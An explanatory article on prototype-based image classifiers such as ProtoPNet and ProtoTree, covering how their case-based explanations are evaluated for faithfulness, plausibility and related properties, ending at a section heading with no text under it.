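# Are prototype-based explanations interpretable? How case-based image classifiers are evaluated beyond accuracy

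## What is a prototype-based classifier, and what does its explanation claim?

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a new input by measuring how closely it resembles examples from the training data. The idea predates deep learning. The nearest-neighbour method, for instance, gives a new item the label of the stored items closest to it. A radiologist does something comparable when judging a suspicious shadow against typical images of tumours, as does a birdwatcher who settles on a species because the wing bars look right. Such a model can offer a case-based explanation, of the form "this input is like that known example".

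Some of these models compare whole images, and others compare parts of images. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, reserves "case-based" for models that point to representative training examples and uses "part-based" for models whose prototypes stand for local regions. It notes that some part-based studies also use the term "case-based reasoning" because their patches come from training scans. The best-known prototype-based image classifiers are part-prototype networks, which base a prediction on how strongly parts of the image match learned prototypes.

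Prototype-based classifiers are appealing because ordinary image classifiers return a label without reasons. Researchers can produce an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map of influential pixels, but this is a separate calculation and may misrepresent how the classifier chose the label. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed avoiding this problem by building the comparison with examples into the classifier. Most later designs descend from its model, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet).

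### How ProtoPNet reaches a prediction

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional neural network, which turns the query image (the new image to be classified) into a grid of features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces a grid of seven rows and seven columns. Each of the 49 positions holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that summarises the visual content around that part of the image.

A prototype is a stored vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave every class ten of them, so a model for 200 bird species holds 2,000. The network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and the vector at each grid position, then converts it into a similarity score:

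similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 scores about 2.40, a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.69, and very distant vectors score close to zero. The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map. The network keeps only the map's maximum, which measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the image.

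Each class then receives a weighted sum of all these maxima. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Take an invented model with two classes, cardinal and blue jay, and one prototype for each: a cardinal's crest and a jay's barred wing. In a new photograph, the best match for the crest lies at a squared distance of 0.1 and the best match for the wing at a squared distance of 1. The class scores are:

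- cardinal: 1 × 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 2.05
- blue jay: 1 × 0.69 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.51

Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the cardinal 93%.

In the first of three training stages, the network's features and the prototypes change together while the final weights stay fixed. The training objective penalises wrong labels and includes a cluster cost, which pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own class, and a separation cost, which pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Both costs depend only on class labels and contain no information about body parts or what people would consider similar.

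The next step is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training patch of the same class, so that every prototype has a picture. An earlier network by Li and colleagues used a decoder to draw its prototypes, but Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. Projection makes the decoder unnecessary, but it also changes the model. Chen and colleagues prove that this change cannot overturn a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little, the other-class weights are zero and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, the margin required by their formula is at least about 14 points.

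The last stage refits the final weights and drives the −0.5 values towards zero to discourage reasoning by elimination, in which the model assigns a bird to one species because it does not resemble another. In the invented example, setting those weights to exactly zero changes the class scores to 2.40 and 0.69 and lowers the cardinal's probability to 85%. The model still predicts a cardinal, but the cardinal's score no longer depends on the poor match with the jay's wing.

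The user sees a scoring sheet. To show where a prototype matched, Chen and colleagues enlarge the similarity map to the size of the photograph and draw a box, the highlighted region, around the area with the highest values. They crop the prototype's own picture in a similar way, using the smallest rectangle around the pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the map. In their example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the sheet pairs the query bird's head with the head of a known red-bellied woodpecker (similarity 6.499) and its wing with the wing of a known one (4.392), then adds up the weighted scores. They tested six networks on bird photographs with and without the prototype layer. Accuracy with the layer was at most 3.5 percentage points lower, and it was higher for two of the networks.

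### Later designs

Five descendants of ProtoPNet recur in the evaluation literature. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes as the nodes of a decision tree. At each node, the image goes down one branch if the prototype is present and down the other if it is absent. A tree for 200 species has about 200 prototypes and makes about eight decisions per image.

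Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object that such a tree can classify an image solely by which prototypes are absent. A bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings could be a sparrow or many other species. Their model, ProtoPool, lets classes share a pool of 202 prototypes and learns which prototypes each class uses. It scores each prototype by the maximum of its similarity map minus the average, so a prototype that matches the whole background equally well scores low.

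*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces TesNet, which replaces distance with the dot product, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way. TesNet keeps the prototypes within a class at right angles to one another to limit overlap, and pushes different classes into separate subspaces. In *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021), each prototype consists of four or nine small parts that shift position to follow the bird's pose, and the model compares vectors by the angle between them.

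*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) departs furthest from the original. It uses each channel of the feature grid as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors, and training pushes every grid position to belong to just one channel. Before the model learns any classes, it learns to assign two altered copies of the same patch to the same prototype. The final weights are never negative and mostly zero, so an image that contains no relevant prototype scores near zero for every class and the model can abstain.

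*Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) compares models that measure similarity in different ways. Despite this variety, nearly every model keeps only the best position for each prototype, so most of them give users much the same kind of explanation.

### Four claims in one explanation

Chen and colleagues based their claim of interpretability on the network's architecture, in which the explanations are "actually used during classification". They supported the claim with worked examples and by pointing to the similarity between the network's procedure and the way people explain an identification. They did not try to measure how interpretable individual prototypes were, because the labelled-concept dataset then available did not suit fine-grained bird recognition.

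*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives three reasons why researchers call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by inspecting the model's design. The third has to be tested empirically, and measuring accuracy is not enough to establish it.

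A user who reads "this is a cardinal because this part looks like that part of a known cardinal" will probably take it to make four claims: the prototype shows something recognisable, the highlighted region is where the match occurred, the two patches look alike, and these matches produced the decision. Even if the cardinal-and-jay model labels every test photograph correctly, each of these claims can still be false.

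A prototype can help a model classify images even if nobody can say what its picture shows. The cardinal patch, for example, might be a blur of feather edge and shadow whose vector separates the two species perfectly. Projection ensures that the picture comes from a real photograph, but not that it shows anything recognizable. *Deep Prototype Learning* says that the meaning of a prototype is "not necessarily observable". A clear picture can also mislead. The PIP-Net paper by Nauta and colleagues describes a toy dataset of clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if the sun or a dog is present. A model could classify every scene correctly using one prototype that responds to either the sun or a dog, even though that prototype stands for no single thing a person would name.

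The box can be in the wrong place. In the invented model, it might surround the crest while the score depends largely on the tail, because convolutional layers blend information from neighbouring areas before the model makes any comparison. If painting over the tail made the "crest" score collapse, the explanation would be wrong about where the evidence was, even though the label was correct.

Likeness is harder to define, because the network computes it from vectors while the user judges it by looking at pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation holds only if two patches look similar to ProtoPNet exactly when they look similar to a person. Imagine that all the cardinal photographs came from one camera that leaves a faint grain, and all the others came from a camera that doesn't. The model might then match a prototype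 of a red crest to a bare branch because both patches carry the grain, and it would still classify every photograph from these two cameras correctly. Something similar happens in real models. When Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to notice, a network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach while still naming the species correctly.

Even when a match looks right, it doesn't show which similarity mattered. A user who sees one red crest paired with another may credit the colour when the score depended on the outline. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much individual visual characteristics contribute to a match.

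The displayed matches may be real and still not be what decided the label. Suppose the invented model has ten prototypes per class and its other-class weights are zero. In one photograph, the three strongest cardinal prototypes score 2.40 each, and so do the three strongest jay prototypes. The remaining seven score 0.69 each for the cardinal and 0.30 each for the jay. The cardinal wins by about 12.0 to 9.3. Because the top three scores for each class cancel exactly, the whole difference comes from the weaker matches, which an explanation that displays only the three best matches leaves out.

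*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) turns this worry into a strict test, in which a set of matches counts as an explanation only if every input that fits it must receive the same label. Soria and colleagues applied the test to trained models by adding prototypes, strongest match first, until no possible values of the remaining scores could change the label. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species needed 314 prototypes on average, whereas explanations usually show about ten, the number that belong to one class. The test is severe because it lets every omitted score take its worst value at once, which perhaps no real photograph would do. The average of 314 is therefore the number of matches needed to guarantee the label, and it is weak evidence of how many mattered in a typical case. Still, ten matches are on average far too few to guarantee the label.

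### Why the tests use bird photographs

Class labels are enough to measure accuracy, but checking what a prototype depicts requires other annotations. Researchers most often use those in CUB-200-2011 (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Crowd workers marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts in each photograph, and the dataset gives the median position from five workers. It also includes a box around each bird and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a particular colour.

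The dataset is suitable partly because all its species share the same basic parts, so "wing" means the same thing in every class. Many species differ only in small details, so comparing parts helps a classifier tell them apart. Part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet train on species labels alone, so the part marks can serve as an independent check. An evaluator can collect the photographs that a prototype matches most strongly and see which marked parts fall inside the highlighted regions. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) also credit the rich annotations with allowing a detailed assessment of prototypes.

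Researchers can answer only some of the questions with CUB's part annotations. Each annotation is a point labelled with the name of a part, so a prototype that responds to anything bright blue may make sense to a person and still correspond to no part, as Nauta and colleagues concede of some PIP-Net prototypes. The annotations also don't record whether two patches look alike, so researchers have to ask people. Accuracy on CUB needs caution too, because Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which Chen and colleagues and many others pretrain their networks. Researchers may therefore be testing a network on some photographs it was already trained on.

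## What makes a prototype explanation good?

Researchers judge explanations by two main standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computed. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that many authors fail to separate the two, and they argue that this is dangerous.

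A prototype explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If the invented cardinal-and-jay model boxes the crest but computes its score mostly from the tail, a birdwatcher would find the explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful. When the model matches a crest to a bare branch because of the camera's grain, the scoring sheet looks absurd, but it is faithful if that match supplied most of the cardinal's score.

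An absurd explanation can be more useful than a plausible one because it can expose a fault in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst kind for the judge to receive.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers usually compare an explanation with evidence marked by people, or ask people for their opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg reject both as measures of faithfulness, because anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. By that rule, the part annotations in CUB cannot establish faithfulness. They can show that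 a prototype consistently matches wings, but not that the wing's pixels produced the score.

Users may also want other things from an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviews 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. A third relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and 22% included a user study. The review proposes checking twelve properties, called Co-12 because their names all begin with "co". They include correctness, which means faithfulness, and coherence, which covers plausibility. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) applies the list to part-prototype networks and suggests how to test each property.

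### Correct by design, except for the picture

Correctness is uncertain for most explanation methods because one procedure makes the prediction and another explains it. Nauta and Seifert argue that part-prototype networks avoid this problem because the explanation e(x) for an image x is the same as the model's output f(x). In ProtoPNet, for example, the full scoring sheet is the calculation of the class scores. The network computes labels only this way, so the classification process is "correct by design".

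Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Rudin therefore recommends models that provide their own explanations, and part-prototype networks aim to do this.

The argument holds for ProtoPNet's final linear step. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) confirms that this step allows a faithful explanation. The scoring sheet reproduces the step exactly, but it doesn't show how the network turned pixels into features.

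Wolf and colleagues also point out that ProtoPNet uses a logarithm to convert distances into similarity scores before adding them up, so distances are not proportional to their effect on the class score. In the cardinal example, raising the squared distance tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, lowers the similarity score only from 2.40 to 0.69. This problem affects maps of raw distances but not sheets that print similarity scores.

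Nauta and Seifert accept that the argument does not guarantee that the prototype's picture is faithful. This is a large exception because, without pictures, the sheet would only list numbered prototypes and scores, and no user could read "this looks like that" from it. The software has to translate each vector into an image patch, and that translation can be wrong even when all the arithmetic is right.

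Wolf and colleagues use a tiny network to prove that enlarging a similarity map can highlight the wrong part of an image. The input is a three-by-three grid with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Two convolutional layers move the 1 down and to the right while shrinking the grid to two by two, so the only active output is at the bottom right. Enlarging that output to the size of the input, as ProtoPNet does with its similarity maps, highlights the bottom-right corner, even though the only input that mattered was at the top left. The example is artificial and shows only that enlarging the map isn't reliable in general. The size of the error in a trained network has to be measured.

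Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable." They give the example of attention mechanisms, which weight the words that a language model reads. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Nauta and Seifert agree that interpretable models should meet the same standards as post-hoc explanations.

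Nauta and Seifert propose two kinds of test for the picture. In a controlled synthetic data check, researchers build images in which they know what determines the class. Yeh and colleagues, for instance, drew coloured shapes, only a few of which determined the class. If a model classifies such images almost perfectly, it has presumably learned the intended rule, and its prototypes should show the shapes that matter. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels or patches in order of their supposed importance and record how the score falls. It should fall faster than it does when the order is random. An addition test does the reverse, starting with an empty image and restoring the most important patches first.

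Prototypes complicate deletion tests because one prototype can match several parts of an image. If researchers mask only one of four car tyres, a tyre prototype will still match the others, so Nauta and Seifert recommend removing every patch that matches strongly enough. Masking also produces images unlike any the network saw in training, and the shape of the mask can reveal the class.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are comprehensiveness, which removes the selected evidence and checks that the score falls, and sufficiency, which keeps only the selected evidence and checks that the score holds up. A box around one of the four tyres would do badly on comprehensiveness, because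 another tyre can supply the maximum, and well on sufficiency, because one tyre is enough. The box doesn't show the user whether that tyre was necessary for the score or sufficient for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to decide what an explanation means before testing whether it is true, and that this choice should depend on how people will use the explanation.

### What else the explanation should do

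**Completeness** is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Nauta and Seifert say that explanations from part-prototype networks deliberately leave out the calculations inside the neural network but fully account for its output. The full scoring sheet does, but the strict test by Soria and colleagues showed that the ten or so matches a user normally sees do not.

Nauta and Seifert also ask whether the explanation is complete enough for a person to predict the model's behavior. In a forward simulation test, participants see the image and the explanation and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual test, they also see the output and predict how it will change when the researchers alter the image. Hase and Bansal found that prototypes helped people in counterfactual tests, but they used text and tabular data, and their prototypes were whole examples, so the result only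 indirectly supports using image patches as prototypes.

**Continuity** means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. The proposed test is to change an image slightly and, if the label stays the same, compare the prototypes found before and after. A model can keep its accuracy and still fail this test. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's accuracy fell only slightly when they altered the brightness, colour and perspective of images. But Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that cropping or rotating an image could make ProtoPNet detect different prototypes, some from other classes. In the same test, ProtoTree's path through its decision tree did not change. Nauta and Seifert recommend training the model with the kinds of variation it will meet in use.

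An explanation that fails a continuity test may still be correct. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many researchers assume that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. But in a part-prototype network, the similarity scores may have changed because the computation itself changed. The new explanation would then accurately describe an unstable model, so continuity and correctness need separate scores.

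**Contrastivity** is the degree to which an explanation distinguishes the predicted class from the alternatives. Heat maps often fail to do this. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Nauta and Seifert argue that part-prototype networks are contrastive by design, since a different label requires different reasoning. Users can also see from the scores why the model didn't choose another class. In the version of the cardinal-and-jay model with no negative weights, the crest scores 2.40 and the wing 0.69. The model would have chosen the jay if the wing had scored above 2.40, which requires a squared distance below 0.1. A ProtoTree user can get a similar answer by following the path upwards from the chosen leaf to the decision that ruled out another species.

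These answers are exact, but they may not help someone looking at the pictures, because two classes can have different scores and nearly identical boxes. Nauta and Seifert therefore suggest checking whether different prototypes match in different places, as a red beak and a long tail should. Another test is whether a separate classifier can recover the right class from the prototype scores or patches. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ran a similar test with people, who correctly guessed the class from a set of prototypes 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. The gap is largely because each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, while ProtoTree's classes share prototypes.

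**Compactness** concerns the size of the explanation. Nauta and Seifert count the prototypes in the whole model and in the explanation of a single image, and check for duplicates. Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. ProtoTree's roughly eight decisions per image fall within that range, while ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class exceed it. Rudin adds, however, that in some fields a smaller model is not more interpretable.

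Using fewer prototypes can also make an explanation less clear or less complete. A single "sun or dog" prototype is more compact than two separate ones, but harder to understand. To reduce participants' workload, Kim and colleagues showed them only the last two prototypes on each ProtoTree path, which made the explanation shorter but less complete.

**Coherence** is how well the explanation fits what people already know and believe. Nauta and Seifert suggest comparing prototypes with annotations and asking users how satisfied they are. For mammograms, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) divides coherence into six measures, including the share of prototypes that are relevant to a diagnosis. None of these tests can establish correctness. In the ProtoPool user study, participants said how certain they were that a patch was distinctive of its class. Their answers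 showed whether the patches matched their expectations, but not whether the model had used the patches properly.

Nauta and Seifert treat five more properties as follows:

| Property | What it asks | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features in the explanation? | Check whether a prototype's strongest matches show one annotated part, or ask people to spot an unrelated patch among them |
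| Composition | Does the format suit the reader? | Present the same prototypes in different ways, such as a scoring sheet and a tree, and compare users' responses |
| Confidence | Does the explanation include reliable estimates of certainty? | Check the reliability of the class probabilities, the matches and the warnings about unfamiliar images |
| Context | Does the explanation meet the needs of its users? | Run laboratory and field studies on realistic tasks |
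| Controllability | Can users adjust or correct the explanation? | Let users disable or change prototypes, then measure accuracy and explanation quality again |

Confidence is a particular problem for ProtoTree. If an unfamiliar image contains none of the tree's prototypes, it still follows the "absent" branches to the leftmost leaf and receives that leaf's label.

Some of these properties are easier to measure automatically than others. Schlinge and colleagues built their benchmark around Co-12, while *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) measures seven of the properties automatically and leaves context and coherence to user studies.

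### Two meanings of consistency

The twelfth property, **consistency**, means that identical inputs receive identical explanations. A trained part-prototype network normally meets this standard because its calculations involve no deliberate randomness. Nauta and Seifert are more concerned with whether explanations stay the same when researchers retrain the same design with different starting values or a different order of training images. The resulting networks may be equally accurate and still learn different prototypes, so they propose comparing explanations across such runs. The ProtoPool paper reports negligible differences between runs in how classes share prototypes, the one aspect of the model it compared.

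Later papers often use "consistency" for the degree to which a prototype matches the same object part in different images, here called part consistency. *ProtoMask* (2025), for example, uses "Consistency" for a prototype's alignment with a specific part. Elhadri and colleagues use both senses in their survey. They report inconsistent explanations across training runs and also list "consistency across images" among the automated measures. Co-12 classifies part consistency under covariate complexity.

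A model can have part consistency without being consistent across training runs, or the reverse. One run might produce a prototype that matches the crest in every photograph, while the next produces a wing prototype instead. Each prototype has perfect part consistency, but the explanation depends on the run. A researcher who fixes every source of randomness could get the same prototype each time, even if it matches a beak in one photograph and a foot in another.

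### Does interpretability belong to the model, the explanation or the user?

Researchers choose different tests partly because they disagree about what interpretability is a property of. Rudin considers it mainly a property of the model. In her view, an interpretable model has a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate effects, that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. An evaluator who takes this view inspects the model's design and counts its components.

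Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also examines the model but sets a stricter standard. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that even linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because they can grow too large. ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has a simple linear final layer, but checking a label by hand means weighing 2,000 similarity scores, and nobody could calculate those scores from the photograph. Lipton also considers whether each part of a model has an intuitive meaning. A prototype with an unrecognisable picture would fail that test, even if the final layer were simple.

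This difference helps explain an apparent contradiction in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues. They call part-prototype networks intrinsically interpretable, then write that the networks "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice" because their prototypes lack meanings that people can understand. The first statement describes the architecture, and the second describes the prototypes it learns.

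In Co-12, Nauta and colleagues treat interpretability as a set of properties that an explanation can have to different degrees. An evaluator measures each property separately and can therefore report, for instance, that a model's explanations are compact but unstable. The list doesn't include a rule for how much stability is worth giving up for a shorter explanation.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. The most direct test has experts do their real work with the system. An easier test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. The easiest uses a numerical substitute instead of people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the type of model is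 interpretable. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. Giving people the same task with each model might provide a comparison that counting components can't.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) turns the user-centred view into a formal condition, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) develops the same idea. Let m be the model, h the user's mental version of it, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x. The user's prediction from the translated input must match the model's translated output. If τ turns a strong match with one prototype into "red crest", a user who reasons "red crest, so cardinal" should reach the model's answer. With the camera-grain prototype, the user would see no crest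 on the bare branch and predict something else. Checking every input is impractical, so experiments can only test a sample.

These approaches can give different results for the same model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People were better at predicting a model's output when it used few features and they could see its workings. However, they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them, and seeing its workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The models were not prototype networks, but the result is a reason not to treat people's ability to predict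 a model's output as evidence that an explanation will improve their decisions.

Explanations that help users perform a task well aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though no explanation reflected the model's reasoning. A prototype system could do the same by showing sharp, well-matched patches with correct labels and blurred ones with errors. It would pass a test of whether people can spot wrong predictions, and only a test on the model itself, such as deleting the highlighted pixels, could reveal that the patches did not affect the score.

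## Does the highlighted region show what the model used?

Software draws the highlighted region in a separate step, after ProtoPNet has computed its scores. It starts with the similarity map, which has 49 cells that each stand for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The software enlarges this map by bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the 49 values, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of the enlarged map's values. ProtoTree's software sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the map, so its region always surrounds a single cell.

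This procedure assumes that a cell near the top right of the map describes only the pixels near the top right of the photograph. But each convolutional layer computes a value from a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so the area that affects a value grows with every layer. Two layers with three-by-three neighbourhoods cover five by five pixels, three cover seven by seven, and layers that shrink the grid make the area grow faster. The pixels that can affect a feature make up its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average receptive field is 100% of the image in most of the networks used with prototypes. The smallest was about 70%, in a network called VGG19. A "crest" score can therefore depend on pixels outside the highlighted region, including those that show the tail, the branch and the sky.

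Carmichael and colleagues point out that the original ProtoPNet paper gives no justification for the enlargement. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature grid just before comparing it with the prototypes, every maximum and every label would stay the same, but most of the boxes would be in the wrong place. The smooth enlarged map also makes 49 numbers look like a pixel-by-pixel measurement. If two distant cells have similarly high scores, the smallest rectangle that holds the top 5% of values can stretch across much of the photograph.

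However, a receptive field contains every pixel that could affect a score, including many that may hardly matter. Finding out how inaccurate the enlarged map usually is requires experiments on trained networks.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, trained ProtoPNet on a dataset in which some horse photographs carry a watermark. For one of the ten horse prototypes, the enlarged map highlighted the lower left corner of a photograph. That corner contained both grass and the watermark, so a user could not tell which one the model had matched.

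Their alternative, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), traces the similarity score back through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j / total input to j) × relevance of j

If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received three quarters of its input from one unit and a quarter from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The calculation repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the horse photograph, PRP assigned high relevance to the letters of the watermark. Gautam and colleagues also found that most of the horse prototypes had picked up the watermark, so removing a single suspicious prototype would not have fixed the model.

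A finer map can look convincing and still be wrong, so Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) used a deletion test to compare enlargement, PRP and SmoothGrad in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel, averages the result over noisy copies of the image and multiplies it by the pixel values.

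For each prototype, the test finds the grid position with the best match and records its score. It then blacks out the pixels that the drawing method ranked highest, from 0.1% of the image up to 2% in steps of 0.1%, and each time divides the new score at that position by the original one. The average of these ratios is the area score. A value of 1 means that deleting the pixels did not change the match score, and a value near 0 means that it removed almost all of it. Because the test follows one grid position, a second matching part, such as another tyre on the same car, cannot make up for the deleted pixels. The 2% limit keeps the altered photographs fairly close to those the network was trained on.

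A shorter version of the work, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds a baseline that deletes pixels according to a random map. In the table, the left-hand number comes from the prototype's own picture and the right-hand number from new test photographs. All four models use a ResNet50 network.

| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random map |
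|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds (cropped) | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

The longer paper gives the same results on a scale where 200 means no loss, so ProtoTree's 0.98 appears there as 196.

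Enlargement does worst of the three methods in every row. For ProtoTree it is barely better than chance, and deleting the pixels in the highlighted region leaves the match almost unchanged. ProtoPNet's enlarged map does much better on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped those photographs to the bird, so even a badly placed region usually covers some of it. On test photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's enlarged map scores 0.88, close to the random map's 0.94.

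The rows are harder to compare with one another because the two models convert distance into similarity differently. ProtoPNet uses the logarithm given earlier, while ProtoTree uses e^(−d²). A prototype's distance from its own picture is zero. If deleting some pixels raises the squared distance to 0.01, ProtoPNet's score halves from 9.21 to 4.61, but ProtoTree's falls only from 1 to 0.99. This sensitivity to small changes may also be why random deletion alone lowers ProtoPNet's average to 0.77 on the prototypes' own bird pictures. The test therefore ranks drawing methods for one model but is a poor guide to which model has the more accurate regions.

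Xu-Darme and colleagues also extended the deletions to 10% of the image to estimate how much of it a match depends on. Following PRP's ranking, they had to delete less than 2% of the image to bring the average score of ProtoPNet's prototypes below a fifth of its original value, but about 7% for ProtoTree. The different formulas could explain some of that gap, but not all of it, because ProtoPNet also needed about 7% when it used VGG19 instead of ResNet50. These areas are far smaller than the receptive fields that Carmichael and colleagues calculated. The two results are compatible because deleting a small part of the image can destroy a match even if thousands of other pixels can also change it.

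### How a drawing error can look like a biased model

In the horse example, a coarse region hid a real fault. A highlighted region can also suggest a fault that doesn't exist. For example, if it lands on a branch behind the bird, a user may reasonably conclude that the model has learned to recognise backgrounds.

To find out how often this conclusion would be wrong, Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines supplied with CUB. They took the 2% of pixels that each drawing method ranked highest and classed a patch as background if less than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test photographs appeared to show background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, leaving one background prototype. SmoothGrad gave 8.7% and 14.5%. Using enlargement to weed out background prototypes would therefore have removed about a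 third of the tree's prototypes, almost always without good reason.

The effect was smaller for ProtoPNet. With ResNet50 and cropped photographs, only 2.0% of its prototypes appeared to show background when drawn by enlargement, compared with 1.3% when drawn by PRP. With VGG19, the figure fell from 15.4% to 10.0%. Most of the apparent bias therefore remained under the better drawing method, and some of these prototypes probably do respond to the background.

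The 5% threshold is lenient, since a patch that is 90% branch and 10% bird would count as showing the bird. In one of the paper's examples, enlargement suggests that ProtoTree is comparing branches, while the other methods show that it also uses the bird. The low figures for PRP mean that ProtoTree rarely relies on the background alone, but they don't measure how much the background contributes.

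Redrawing the regions is the easiest remedy because it requires no retraining and doesn't change any predictions. It could also be necessary for ProtoPool, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, which Xu-Darme and colleagues note inherited ProtoPNet's code, although they didn't test any of the three.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

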